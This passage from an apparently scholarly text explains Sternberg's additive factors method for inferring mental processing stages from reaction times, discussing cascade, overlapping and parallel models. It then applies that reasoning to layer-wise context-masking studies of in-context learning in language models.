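For clear digits in the first session, the intercept α was about 372 milliseconds and the slope β about 36. If people make the comparisons one at a time, as Sternberg thinks, β is the time for one comparison. α is the time for everything else, including encoding the digit into an internal representation to compare with the set.

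The checkerboard could slow either operation. If people compared a raw image of the digit with the checkerboard still on it, every comparison would take longer and the line would become steeper. If encoding removed the checkerboard first, the whole line would move up and keep its slope. A steeper line would mean that legibility and set size interact, while parallel lines would mean that their effects add.

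The checkerboard raised the intercept by 67 milliseconds in the first session and by 64 in the second, about a week later. In the first session it also raised the slope by about a fifth, or 7.6 milliseconds per digit. It therefore added roughly 75 milliseconds to reaction time in that session with one digit in memory and 98 with four, an interaction of 23 milliseconds. In the second session the slope rose by only 2.7 milliseconds per digit, which was not statistically significant.

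Sternberg concluded that encoding removes most of the checkerboard before the comparison begins. He also inferred that encoding has not yet converted the digit to a name at that point, since a name would carry no trace of the checkerboard and degradation would not have changed the slope in either session. His claim that degradation no longer slowed the comparison in the second session is less secure. The standard error of the effect on the slope in that session was 3.8 milliseconds, so the effect could still have been as large as in the first.

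The first session also illustrates why an interaction doesn't rule out separate stages. Encoding may have finished before comparison started but produced an imperfect result that slowed the comparison.

The checkerboard slowed "yes" and "no" responses almost equally, by 84.8 and 84.2 milliseconds in the first session, so legibility and response type also had additive effects. By 1969 Sternberg had combined such results into a model with four stages, each affected by a different factor. People first encode the digit, which takes longer if it is hard to read. They compare it with the memorised set, which takes longer if the set is larger, and then decide whether there was a match, which takes longer if the answer is no. Finally, they select and organise the response, which takes longer if they rarely have to make it.

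This order follows from what each operation needs. A person must encode a digit before comparing it, and compare it before deciding whether it matched. The additive effects do not establish the order, because the stage times would add up to the same total in any order.

In *The Discovery of Processing Stages*, Anderson, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced a method that estimates the number and duration of stages from electrical recordings at the scalp. When they applied it to data from Sternberg's task, they located the effect of set size in a late stage of comparison or decision.

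### A night without sleep

The method can also show which stage a third factor influences. Sternberg's main example is the sleep-deprivation experiment by Sanders and colleagues (1982). Sixteen people saw one of the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 as a pattern of dots and said a number aloud. The digit was either intact or degraded by extra dots. People named the digit they saw in the familiar mapping, while in the unfamiliar one they said "three" for 2, "four" for 3, "five" for 4 and "two" for 5. They did all this once after a normal night and once after a night awake in the laboratory.

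Earlier studies had suggested that degradation slows the identification of the stimulus and an unfamiliar mapping slows the selection of the response. A lack of sleep added 17 milliseconds to the reaction time for intact digits and 98 for degraded ones, a large interaction. The unfamiliar mapping slowed responses by almost exactly the same amount with and without sleep, and this amount also hardly depended on whether the digit was degraded. Mean reaction times differed from an additive pattern by about 1 millisecond for mapping and sleep, and by about 3 for mapping and degradation. If a lack of sleep slowed all thinking, it should have increased the effects of both degradation and the unfamiliar mapping.

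The additive effects suggest two stages, with the mapping influencing one and degradation the other. Sleep loss interacts with degradation but not with the mapping, so it appears to influence identification but not response selection.

Sanders and colleagues also varied a fourth factor, the time of day, which provided a check. It interacted with sleep loss and with degradation but not with the mapping, so by the same reasoning it influences identification. (Sternberg's article assigns it to response selection, evidently a slip, since that contradicts the pattern it describes.) Sternberg also cites Humphrey, Kramer and Stanny (1994), who used the peak of a brain signal to divide reaction time into an early and a late part. Their data also suggested that sleep loss affects only perception.

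Degradation slowed responses slightly less with the unfamiliar mapping than with the familiar one. The difference was not significant, but each factor had only two levels, which is too few to tell whether it was systematic. The original data no longer exist, so Sternberg had to read the means off a published graph and estimate their precision indirectly.

People also failed to respond on about 11% of trials. These trials have no reaction times, so Sternberg analysed the missing responses separately. If a response requires every stage to succeed, and the stages fail independently, the probability of a response is the product of the stages' probabilities of success. For example, two stages that succeed on 95% and 94% of trials would together produce a response on about 89%. Factors that influence different stages should then have multiplicative effects on this probability. The pattern was much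 the same as for reaction time. Sleep loss strengthened the effect of degradation and left the effect of the mapping nearly unchanged, although degradation and mapping interacted slightly this time.

### Separate modifiability

Inferring stages from reaction times is one application of a more general criterion, which Sternberg calls separate modifiability. Two processes are distinct if each can be changed without changing the other. The evidence is a pair of factors with selective influence, meaning that each factor changes a different one of the two processes and leaves the other alone.

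How researchers look for selective influence depends on what they measure. A composite measure, such as reaction time, reflects several processes, so researchers also need a combination rule, which is a hypothesis about how the processes' contributions combine. The rule is addition for stages and reaction time, and it was multiplication for missing responses. A pure measure reflects only one process, so it needs no combination rule.

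Seth Roberts (1981) found a pair of pure measures in rats. The rats had learned that pressing a lever would produce food a fixed time after a light or sound came on. On some trials no food came, and the rats pressed faster and faster until about the time when it was due, then slowed down. Roberts suspected that an internal clock determines when the pressing peaks and that a separate process determines how fast the rats press. He varied the time at which food became available and the proportion of trials on which it did, with these effects (± marks the standard error):

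| Change | Time of the peak (seconds) | Rate at the peak (presses per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Food due after 40 seconds instead of 20 | +20 ± 1 | −1.3 ± 2.5 |
| Food on 80% of trials instead of 20% | +1.1 ± 1.0 | +42 ± 5 |

The argument needs all four results. If Roberts had only the top row, in which the time of food shifts the peak but not the rate, the rate might just be a measure that hardly anything changes. The increase of 42 presses per minute with more frequent food rules this out. Those three results would still leave open the possibility that anything that changes the rate also changes the clock. The fourth result, that more frequent food leaves the peak time unchanged, excludes that possibility. It would mean little if the frequency of food had no effect on anything, but the increase in presses shows that it does.

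Roberts did not test the combination of late and infrequent food. He didn't have to, because he used pure measures, although the test would have shown whether the selective effects held more generally. A composite measure requires testing every combination, because the prediction is about how the effects combine.

Separate modifiability is harder to judge when a process B uses the result of an earlier process A, as later stages often do. If A changes B, the two are not separately modifiable. Sternberg's solution is to distinguish an operation from the material it works on, so a measure of B should reflect how B operates and not what A supplies. None of these studies concerns neural networks, but the same distinction would apply to a network that finds an antonym and then capitalises it. Changing the input word changes the antonym to be capitalised, but need not change how the network capitalises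 it.

### A brain signal between two stages

Smulders, Kok and colleagues (1995) used pure and composite measures in the same experiment. Fourteen people saw a digit and responded with the left or right hand. The digit was intact or degraded, and the response was one keystroke or a sequence of three. The experimenters also recorded the lateralized readiness potential, the scalp signal that appears when the brain begins to prepare one hand. On average, the signal began 264 milliseconds after the digit appeared, and the response followed 152 milliseconds later.

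If the onset of the signal marks a boundary between two stages, a degraded digit should lengthen only the first interval and a complex response only the second. Sternberg gives these figures, in milliseconds:

| | Digit to onset of signal | Onset of signal to response | Whole reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean duration | 264 | 152 | 416 |
| Effect of a degraded digit | 34 ± 6 | 1 ± 8 | 35 ± 3 |
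| Effect of a complex response | 4 ± 8 | 21 ± 7 | 25 ± 7 |

The two intervals behave like pure measures of two processes. The reaction times lead to the same conclusion without the brain signal, because the interaction between the two factors was only 2 ± 5 milliseconds. The effect of degradation on the first interval and the effect of response complexity on the second are also enough, alone, to predict the differences between the four mean reaction times to within a few milliseconds.

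The brain signal is also evidence against perceptual and motor processing alternating repeatedly, which reaction times alone cannot rule out. If they had alternated, it would be odd for one moment to separate nearly all of the effect of degradation from nearly all of the effect of response complexity. However, the individual figures are not very precise. With a standard error of 8 milliseconds, the complex response could have lengthened the first interval by an undetected 10 or 15 milliseconds, although Sternberg thinks the published standard errors are probably too large.

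### Demands on the experimenter

The method avoids assuming pure insertion only if changing a factor's level makes an operation faster or slower without adding, removing or replacing one. Keeping the instructions the same does not guarantee this. When people recall a list of words in any order, their instructions stay the same throughout, but many psychologists think that they first report what is still in short-term memory and then search long-term memory. If so, comparing early and late recall amounts to comparing two tasks. A larger memorised set, on the other hand, adds more comparisons of the same kind, which Sternberg does not regard as a change of task.

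Even if two processes are distinct, the experimenter may vary the wrong factor. In signal-detection experiments, researchers have tried to influence only the decision, not perception, by changing the payoffs for correct answers. But the rewards each response actually earns also depend on how well the subject perceives the difference between the signals. In experiments with pigeons, perception and decision looked approximately separable only when the analysis used the ratio of rewards the birds received for the two responses.

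Differences in accuracy can also mislead. Pachella explains that researchers usually treat reaction time as the shortest time in which a person can respond correctly, and discard incorrect responses. If people are more careful in one condition than in another, part of the difference in reaction time comes from that caution. In the 1967 experiment, Sternberg charged the students for errors as well as for slow responses, and they made errors on only 2 to 3% of the trials he analysed.

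Using more than two levels of each factor makes the test much stronger. A small interaction found with two levels might be chance or the beginning of a trend, and more levels show whether the effect of one factor grows steadily as the other increases. They can also show that a factor starts to influence a different operation at its extremes, or that an effect rises and then falls, which two levels would miss if they happened to give the same result.

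Clark (1958) measured how fast rats pressed a lever for food after seven different periods without eating and at three feeding frequencies. The effects multiplied, so Sternberg took logarithms, which turn products into sums. An additive model then explained 99.89% of the variation between conditions. Adding an interaction that grew steadily with both factors explained only another 0.02%.

Precision matters most, because the argument depends on effects being absent. An ordinary significance test rejects the hypothesis of no effect only if the data contradict it, so a small or careless experiment will usually detect no interaction between two factors, even if there is one. If the main effects are 35 and 25 milliseconds, an interaction of 2 ± 5 milliseconds is informative, but 2 ± 40 is compatible with either no interaction or one as large as the main effects.

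Sternberg suggests borrowing a method from drug testing. To show that two drugs are equivalent, researchers first state how large a difference would matter, then assume that the drugs differ by at least that much until the data show otherwise. He also proposes a simpler rule for brain imaging, in which the effects that should be absent might average no more than about 10% of those that should be present. In the brain-signal data of Smulders and colleagues, the effects that should be absent average 2.5 milliseconds and those that should be present average 27.5. The ratio is 9%, which just passes.

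### Support without proof

If the operations are stages and each factor influences a different one (selective influence), the factors' effects should add. Van Zandt and Ratcliff objected in 1995 that additive effects are evidence of serial order only if one assumes selective influence. Sternberg replies that researchers don't have to establish selective influence first, because when a prediction from two hypotheses together comes true, both gain support. In the sleep experiment, nobody had shown independently that the unfamiliar mapping did not affect identification, but the additive effects were themselves evidence that it didn't.

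But additive effects do not prove that two factors influence separate stages. Both could influence a single stage and each happen to add a fixed amount of time to it. Additivity is stronger evidence for separate stages when it would be unlikely without them. A single additive result from a noisy experiment is therefore weak evidence. The sleep experiment is more convincing because three factors formed a consistent pattern and a fourth then fitted it.

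A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The operations may not be stages, or they may be stages, but the experimenter chose two factors that both influence the same one. Sternberg accepts that nobody can prove two processes inseparable, since someone might still find factors that separate them. The hypothesis that they are separate is therefore difficult to refute, and in practice a researcher has to give it up after enough well-chosen factors have failed to support it.

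Several models in which the operations overlap in time also produce additive or nearly additive effects. In those Sternberg knew of in 2013, the effects add because each factor influences a different process. These models therefore weaken the case that the processes are stages, occurring one after another, without weakening the case that they are distinct.

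## Models that produce additive effects without stages

In a stage model, an operation passes on its result only when it has finished. *On the time relations of mental processes*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist James McClelland, analyzes a cascade model, in which every operation runs all the time and keeps passing on whatever it has so far. Two factors can still have almost perfectly additive effects on reaction time in this model.

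### The cascade model

The model has a series of levels, which might encode a stimulus, identify it and select a response. Each level has an activation, a number for how much of its result is available. When the stimulus appears, the input to level 1 jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. The activation of each level then moves towards its input, and moves faster the further away it is:

da1/dt = k1(1 − a1)

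da2/dt = k2(a1 − a2)

and so on down the series, where k1 and k2 are the rates of the levels. On its own, level 1 follows the curve a1(t) = 1 − e^(−k1·t). If its time constant 1/k1 is 100 milliseconds, it reaches 63% of its final activation after 100 milliseconds and 86% after 200. Level 2 starts to rise straight away, but slowly, because level 1 has little to pass on at first. With n levels, all with different rates, the last one follows

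an(t) = 1 − Σi Ki·e^(−ki·t), where Ki is the product of kj/(kj − ki) over all the other levels j.

The person responds when aₙ reaches a criterion c, which varies from trial to trial according to a normal distribution. Without this variation, every reaction time in a condition would be the same.

To see why effects can add, suppose that one level is much slower than the others and has rate r. By the time of the response, the exponential terms for the faster levels have almost vanished. Setting an equal to c and solving for the time gives

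t ≈ (1/r)·ln[1/(1 − c)] − (1/r)·Σj ln(1 − r/kj),

where the sum runs over the faster levels. Each faster level has its own term, which doesn't contain the rate of any other faster level. Slowing one of them therefore adds about the same time regardless of how fast the others are.

For example, take a slow level with a time constant of 200 milliseconds, a criterion of 0.8, and two faster levels, A and B. The full equation gives these reaction times in milliseconds:

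| | B has time constant 30 | B has time constant 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A has time constant 20 | 375 | 400 |
| A has time constant 40 | 399 | 424 |

Slowing A adds 24 milliseconds in both columns, so a researcher would conclude from this table that A and B were stages. Even a factor that influences the slow level has a nearly additive effect. Raising the slow level's time constant from 200 to 250 increases the reaction time by about 80 milliseconds but changes the effect of slowing A by less than 1 millisecond.

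These numbers are consistent with McClelland's general result. As in stage models, factors that change the rates of different processes should have additive effects, while factors that change the rate of the same process tend to interact.

The usual inference from an interaction can also fail. Meyer and colleagues note that the cascade model can produce interactions between factors that influence different processes. This happens, for instance, when one factor changes how high the activation eventually goes rather than how fast it gets there. If a faint stimulus lowers the final activation from 1 to 0.9 and the criterion stays at 0.8, the response comes 118 milliseconds later when the slow level has a time constant of 200 milliseconds, and 147 milliseconds later when the time constant is 250. The interaction is 29 milliseconds, although one factor changed the input and the other changed the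 slow level.

In 1982 F. Gregory Ashby derived exact predictions for the distribution of reaction times in the cascade model. He had to exclude trials on which the model never responds because the normally distributed criterion is higher than the activation ever gets. According to Sternberg, the model in this form can come close to additive effects on both the means and the variances of reaction times. The approximation above suggests that for this to happen, the factors must change rates, not final activations, and at least one level should be clearly slower than the levels the factors influence.

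The variances add trivially, because both effects on variance are almost zero. In the approximation, the criterion appears only in the term for the slow level, so slowing A delays every response by the same amount and leaves the variance unchanged. In most real experiments, slower conditions are also more variable, so the model could fail here.

In his dissertation, *On the Role of Pure Insertion and Selective Influence in Reaction Time*, Ashby found that the cascade model mimics selective influence better than it mimics pure insertion, which Donders's method assumes. He derived tests of both assumptions that use the whole distribution of reaction times. When he applied one of these tests to memory-scanning data, the results tentatively supported pure insertion of a stage with an exponentially distributed duration.

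### Processes that overlap

Overlap does not require continuous activation. Suppose that process B can start as soon as process A is half finished, and that B always ends after A. Then

RT = ½T(A) + T(B).

If process B starts when process A is half finished, and the response comes when B ends, reaction time is half the duration of A plus the duration of B. A factor that lengthens A from 200 to 260 milliseconds then increases reaction time by 30 milliseconds, however long B takes. The effects of this factor and one that lengthens B are exactly additive, although the second half of A always takes place while B is running. Reaction times alone cannot reveal the overlap, because two successive stages, the first half as long as A and the second as long as B, would produce identical data.

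The additivity depends on B ending last. If B takes only 60 milliseconds and the response also has to wait for A, lengthening B to 120 adds 20 milliseconds to the reaction time when A takes 200 and nothing when A takes 260. Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, used such interactions. His method comes from project scheduling, where a project takes as long as its longest chain of jobs that must wait for one another. In a task with both serial and concurrent processes, factors that prolong separate processes generally interact, but the interactions have a simple form that lets a researcher work out part of the schedule, including the order of some processes. Schweickert applied the method to a Stroop task.

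Miller, van der Ham and Sanders (1995), in *Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity*, studied how much additive effects depend on the activation equation, the rule by which a process's output builds up. Sternberg reports that a range of their overlapping models produced nearly additive effects on means, and a few also did so on variances. But Miller (1993) had found that another family of overlapping models generally did not produce additive effects. An additive result therefore excludes some kinds of overlap, but researchers need to say which kinds they mean.

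### When serial and parallel models make the same predictions

In the 1960s Ulric Neisser and his colleagues found that people could search a display for ten target letters about as fast as for one or two, though with more errors. Such results suggested that people search in parallel. Meyer and colleagues recount that Townsend proved in 1974 that some parallel models can also mimic serial processing by producing search times that increase in a straight line with the number of items.

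A memory search with two comparisons can take the same average time whether the comparisons run in series or in parallel. In the serial version, a person makes one comparison and then the other. Each takes 50 milliseconds on average, and the durations are exponentially distributed, so a comparison is equally likely to end in the next millisecond however long it has lasted. In the parallel version, both comparisons start together but share a fixed capacity, so each runs at half speed. Each would take 100 milliseconds on average at that speed, but the first of the two to finish does so after an average of 50. The remaining comparison then gets the full capacity and takes another 50 milliseconds on average.

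In both versions, the total time is the sum of two independent exponential times, each with a mean of 50 milliseconds. The two versions therefore have the same average, 100 milliseconds, and the same whole distribution, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. With n items, both take 50n milliseconds on average.

The mimicry depends on the shared capacity. If each comparison ran at full speed regardless of the others, and the person waited for all of them to finish, the average times for one, two and three items would be 50, 75 and about 92 milliseconds. Each added item adds less time than the one before, so a precisely measured straight line would count against a model without shared capacity.

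A cascade can imitate stages just as exactly. The activation of its last level, an(t), follows the same equation as the proportion of trials on which a series of stages with exponential durations has finished by time t. Suppose the criterion were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of following a normal distribution. By time t, the cascade would have responded on every trial with a criterion below an(t), which is a proportion an(t) of all trials. Its reaction times would then have the same distribution as those of the stages, with exactly additive effects on means and variances.

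### Does a single process produce additive effects?

In all of these models, each factor influences a different process. Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, made the more radical claim that a single process can produce additive effects even when both factors influence it.

Their evidence concerned the Stroop task. In an earlier experiment with Ingram, they had varied the saturation of the coloured type over five levels, from pale to vivid. The word named the same colour (congruent), named a different one (incongruent) or was neutral. This gave 15 mean reaction times for each of 20 people. Paler colours and incongruent words both slowed responses, and the two effects were additive. Sternberg calls these data beautiful. They fit his two-stage account of the task if saturation influences only the first stage and the word only the second.

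Stafford and Gurney then simulated two existing models, a neural network of the Stroop task by Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) and Ratcliff's diffusion model of decisions. In the network, information about the colour and the word passes through separate connections to the same response units. Stafford and Gurney regarded both models as single-stage and reported that both accounted for the additive effects. They concluded that it is invalid to infer separate stages from additive factors.

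Sternberg replied in 2013 that the simulated effects were not additive. If they were, the difference between incongruent and neutral words would be the same at every level of saturation, and so would the difference between neutral and congruent words. In arbitrary units, the simulation gave:

| Saturation | Incongruent minus neutral | Neutral minus congruent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.77 | 2.15 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
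| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.47 | 1.04 |

The differences for incongruent words first fall and then rise, and the largest is 77% greater than the smallest. For congruent words, the largest difference is more than twice the smallest. These deviations are not experimental noise. Stafford and Gurney had not fitted the model to the data, and doing so might have constrained it further.

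The middle of the table fits their claim better. If a value of 1.00 in the incongruent column corresponded to 50 milliseconds, the differences at the three middle levels would be 55, 50 and 56 milliseconds. These would look additive, since the standard error of each mean in the experiment was about 5 milliseconds. At the lowest saturation, however, the difference would be about 88 milliseconds. An experimenter who tested only the middle levels could therefore mistake this model for an additive one, but the actual experiment included all five levels.

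Sternberg also objected to a feature he calls locked inputs. In the version of the model that supposedly gave additive effects, a paler colour delayed recognition of the word as much as discrimination of the colour. Stafford and Gurney had concluded that the model could not produce additive effects without locked inputs. But the speed of word recognition probably depends mainly on the brightness contrast between the word and its background, which the experimenters had kept constant. They had also run a second experiment in which the word was white and the colour appeared in a separate patch, so the patch's saturation could not affect the word's legibility. The results were similar to those of the first experiment. If pale type had slowed word recognition in the first experiment, the results should have differed more.

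Part of the disagreement is about what the additive factors method claims. As Meyer and colleagues state the method's rule, researchers may conclude that there are at least two stages whenever effects are additive. A single counterexample would refute that rule. Sternberg treats additive effects as support for stages, not proof, so he sees a model without stages as a competitor that must also account for the rest of the data as well as stages do.

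### Looking beyond the mean

In 1993 Roberts and Sternberg compared stages with two competitors, the cascade model and an alternate-pathways model. In the alternate-pathways model, a person uses process A on some trials and process B on the others. If the probability of using A is p, the mean reaction time is

p·T(A) + (1 − p)·T(B).

A factor that influences only A and a factor that influences only B have exactly additive effects on this mean, although no trial includes both processes. The variances behave differently. In this invented example, each process takes 400 milliseconds, or 480 when its factor makes it harder, and p is one half. The stage model has the same means but no random variation:

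| | Stages (ms) | Alternate pathways (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor harder | 400 | 400 |
| Only A's factor harder | 440 | 480 or 400 |
| Only B's factor harder | 440 | 400 or 480 |
| Both factors harder | 480 | 480 |

If the durations of two stages are independent, the factors' effects on the variance of reaction time should add. With alternate pathways, the variance is 1,600 when one factor is harder and zero when both are, whereas additive effects would give 3,200 when both are harder.

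Roberts and Sternberg also tested whole distributions. Their mixture test pools the reaction times from the top and bottom rows and compares them with the pooled times from the two middle rows. Alternate pathways predict the same distribution in both pools, and in the table, half the times in each pool are 400 and half are 480. The stages fail this test because one pool contains times of 400 and 480, while the other contains only 440.

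Their summation test adds reaction times instead of pooling them. The researcher pairs every time from the top row with every time from the bottom row and adds each pair, then does the same with the two middle rows. If the stages have independent durations, the two distributions of sums should match, because both sets of sums contain each stage once in its easy form and once in its hard form. In the table, the stages give 880 for every sum, while alternate pathways give 880 for the outer rows but 800, 880 or 960 for the middle rows.

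The summation test is informative only if the factors change the shape of the distributions. If they shift every reaction time by a fixed amount, and the shifts add, any mechanism will pass, including a cascade in which the factors influence fast levels. Roberts and Sternberg therefore checked that the factors changed the shape of the distributions in their data. They also worked out which combinations of several statistics the cascade model could produce and compared these with the data. Even in the best-fitting case, the model produced too much variance.

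They analysed five data sets from four experiments, on detection, identification, classification and overlapping tasks. Of the three models, only the stage model with independent durations passed their tests. This is better evidence for serial order than additive means alone. But the cascade they rejected was McClelland and Ashby's, and a cascade with a uniformly distributed criterion would pass every test that stages with exponential durations pass. Sternberg also acknowledges that if stage durations are correlated, there are few ways to tell a stage model from some of its competitors.

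Townsend and Nozawa (1995) developed factorial tests of whether two processes run one after the other or at the same time. Suppose that people watch two lights, each of which can be bright or dim, and that dimming a light lengthens its detection from 200 to 260 milliseconds. In one task, they respond only when they have detected both lights. In another, detecting either one is enough. If people detect the lights serially in the second task, they begin with each light on half of the trials. The mean times, leaving out everything except detection, would be:

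| Arrangement | Both bright | One dim | Both dim | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both needed | 400 | 460 | 520 | 0 |
| Serial, either enough | 200 | 230 | 260 | 0 |
| Parallel, both needed | 200 | 260 | 260 | −60 |
| Parallel, either enough | 200 | 200 | 260 | +60 |

The sign of the interaction separates the two parallel arrangements from each other and from the serial ones. To separate the two serial arrangements, Townsend and Nozawa calculated the same interaction for the proportion of trials still without a response at each moment. When either light is enough, the interaction is zero throughout, which is the condition the mixture test checks. When both lights are needed, it is first negative and then positive, and the two parts cancel out in the mean.

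These predictions assume selective influence, so dimming one light must not slow the detection of the other. Parallel processes that share a fixed capacity violate this assumption, because a harder detection takes capacity from the other. If the response requires both detections and the capacity is always fully in use, the total time depends only on the total work. An extra 60 milliseconds of work then always adds 60 milliseconds, so the interaction is zero, as it is for serial processes.

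Sternberg's case for distinct processes holds even where these models undermine serial order. Dimming one light adds work to only one of the two detections, even when they share capacity, and in the cascade model each factor changes the rate of a different level. Stafford and Gurney's model would have been an exception if its effects had been additive. The alternate-pathways model has two separately modifiable processes with no order at all, because a person never carries out both on the same trial.

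## Hiding the examples from a given layer onwards

A model that infers its task from examples in the prompt must use those examples at some layer. In context masking from a layer, researchers block the model's access to the examples from a chosen layer onwards and test what it can still do. If it still answers correctly without access from layer 16 onwards, it had already extracted the necessary information in earlier layers. Yang and colleagues' main evidence that a model picks up the rules for two subtasks one after the other comes from this method.

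### What the mask removes

An attention head at position i computes a score A(i, j) for each position j up to and including i. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head takes information from each position in proportion to its weight. The mask adds a term m(j) to every score before the softmax, equal to −∞ if token j belongs to the examples and 0 otherwise. The weight that position i gives to position j is then

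w(i, j) = e^(A(i, j) + m(j)) / Σk e^(A(i, k) + m(k)).

The examples get no weight because e^(−∞) is zero. To hide them from layer l onwards, the researcher applies this mask in layer l and all later layers.

The layers before l run as usual, so the vectors at the query word and after it keep all the information they have already received from the examples. From layer l onwards, these positions can still attend to one another, and the MLP blocks still update their vectors. The vectors at the example positions no longer affect the answer, because the query word and the positions after it can't attend to them.

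### Finding the layer where a model recognises its task

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) introduced the method in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* to find out when a model has recognised its task. In their main experiments, they gave models five sentences with translations, then a new sentence, all marked only with "Q:" and "A:" so that the labels would not reveal the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, translation quality rose from almost useless to almost its best as the start of the mask moved up by a few layers. Quality levelled off around layer 16 for translation into French and layer 13 for translation into English. In GPT-Neo, an older model that also has 32 layers, it levelled off only around layer 25.

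These curves might just mean that late layers don't need to read anything in the prompt. An earlier version of the paper, *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024), tested this by also hiding the sentence to be translated. Performance then recovered only when the hiding started at a much later layer, and in GPT-Neo and Llama 7B it never reached the normal level. So the models still needed to read the sentence after they could do without the examples.

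Sia and colleagues describe their subject as recognising a task rather than learning one. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) draws this distinction between using examples to identify a familiar task and using them to learn a new relation between inputs and outputs. The subtasks that Yang and colleagues chose are probably familiar too, since any language model's training data includes antonyms and capital letters. If so, the examples only have to indicate which known operations to apply.

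### The X-shaped curves

Yang and colleagues applied the mask to their 15 two-step tasks. In five, the model has to find a word or a fact and change its case, and in four it has to find a word or a fact and translate it. In another four it has to pick an item from a list and find something related to it, and in the last two it has to pick an item and either capitalise it or give its first letter.

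The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each task had 500 prompts, and the results are averages over five runs with different random seeds. For every starting layer of the mask, the experiments measured how often the model gave the final answer, such as "Slow", and how often it gave an intermediate one, such as "slow" or "Fast".

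If a model learns the whole task at once, its answers should change directly from useless to "Slow" as the mask starts later. If it learns the two rules separately, some masks should produce an intermediate answer. Yang and colleagues found the second pattern across their tasks. As the mask starts later, the intermediate answer first becomes common and is then replaced by the final one, so the two curves cross in an X. They interpret the crossing as the boundary between learning the first rule and learning the second.

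The intermediate answers are informative because none of the examples contains one. A model that had merely associated "fast" with "Slow" in this setting would not be expected to answer "slow". So the model can apply one rule without the other, at least when the examples are hidden. It is harder to tell from the curves whether the model reads the two rules in separate stages.

### Reading a rule and carrying it out

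Masking tests only whether a model has read a rule by a given layer, not whether it has carried the rule out, because all the later layers still run. If a 32-layer model answers "slow" when the mask starts at layer 16, it may have found the antonym in layer 10 or in layer 25. It could also read the antonym rule at layer 12 and the capitalisation rule at layer 16, then apply both in layer 20. Yang and colleagues test execution separately, by decoding the layers.

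Masking doesn't show when the model worked out a rule either. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how information moves between positions in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, on five tasks. In the lower half of the network, the vectors at the example positions take in information from the rest of their own example and from earlier examples. Most of the transfer to the last position, which produces the answer, happens in the middle and upper layers. The last position seems to take the task from the examples and not the particular words, because replacing the examples with other valid ones for the same task did no harm.

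The exchange between examples matters most for some of the operations in Yang and colleagues' tasks. When Bakalova and colleagues blocked this exchange, accuracy fell to less than 60% of normal on capitalising words and on naming the capitals of countries, but stayed at 85% or more on the other three tasks.

The model could therefore have computed both rules at the example positions by layer 8, then copied one to the last position at layer 12 and the other at layer 16. The X-shaped curves would then show the order in which the rules reached the last position.

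### Overlapping curves that cross

An invented example, which does not come from Yang and colleagues, shows that the curves can cross without a boundary. Suppose that a model acquires the two rules independently and gradually. If the mask starts at layer l, the probabilities that it has the antonym rule and the capitalisation rule are

p1 = 1/(1 + e^(−(l − 12)/3))

p2 = 1/(1 + e^(−(l − 16)/3)).

These are S-shaped logistic curves centred on layers 12 and 16, with a width parameter of 3 layers. Each takes about 13 layers to climb from 10% to 90%, so they overlap heavily. If the model has only the antonym rule, with probability p1(1 − p2), it answers "slow". If it has both rules, with probability p1p2, it answers "Slow". If it has only the capitalisation rule, it answers "Fast".

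| Mask starts at layer | p1 | p2 | "slow" | "Slow" | "Fast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 21% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 14 | 66% | 34% | 44% | 22% | 12% |
| 16 | 79% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 94% | 79% | 20% | 74% | 5% |

The intermediate answer peaks at layer 14 and then declines as the final answer rises, and the two cross at layer 16. The crossing does not mark a switch from one stage to the next, since p1 and p2 both rise by 29 percentage points between layers 12 and 16.

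The curves cross where p1(1 − p2) = p1p2, so p2 = ½. Since p1 cancels, the crossing depends only on the second rule. The curves would still cross at layer 16 if the first rule were also centred on layer 16 and the model acquired both rules at the same rate, although "slow" would then never exceed 25%. As with the cascade model of reaction times, processes that overlap throughout can produce an orderly pattern.

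The height of the peak is more informative than the crossing. If some mask made the model answer "slow" on nearly every prompt, the first rule would nearly always take effect before the second. A low peak is ambiguous, because it can occur even when the order is strict. Suppose that on each prompt the capitalisation rule takes effect abruptly, exactly four layers after the antonym rule, but that the layers vary from prompt to prompt so that p1 and p2 are the same as in the table. The probability of "slow" is then p1 − p2, which never exceeds 32% and so peaks lower than in the table.

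The answer "Fast" could help to distinguish these cases. It never occurs if the antonym rule always comes first, but reaches 12% if the rules are independent. Its absence would be weak evidence, though, because a model without the antonym rule might produce a different answer instead of capitalising the query word.

Even a high peak would not rule out overlap, because accuracy depends only on which word gets the highest score. Suppose a model gathers evidence for both rules at the same pace, 5% of the total per layer. It needs 40% to answer with an antonym, but 80% to override its tendency to write ordinary words in lower case. It would then have enough evidence for the antonym after 8 layers and for the capital letter after 16. Any mask starting between those layers would produce "slow" on every prompt, even though the model had been processing both rules from the first layer.

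Such habits seem to affect the translation results. Sia and colleagues link the earlier levelling off for translation into English to the dominance of English in the models' training data.

Other experiments suggest that gradual and simultaneous acquisition are both realistic. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that models extract information about the task from the examples progressively across layers. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) mixed examples of several tasks in one prompt, and models produced answers to all of them in a single call, with probabilities that reflected the mixture. So a transformer doesn't have to acquire one rule at a time. However, Llama-3.1-8B's translations improved fairly abruptly, within a few layers. Sia and colleagues saw only a gradual rise when Llama 2 wrote computer code, which it does poorly. How sharply a curve rises may therefore depend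 on how well the model can do the task.

### Masking as pure deletion

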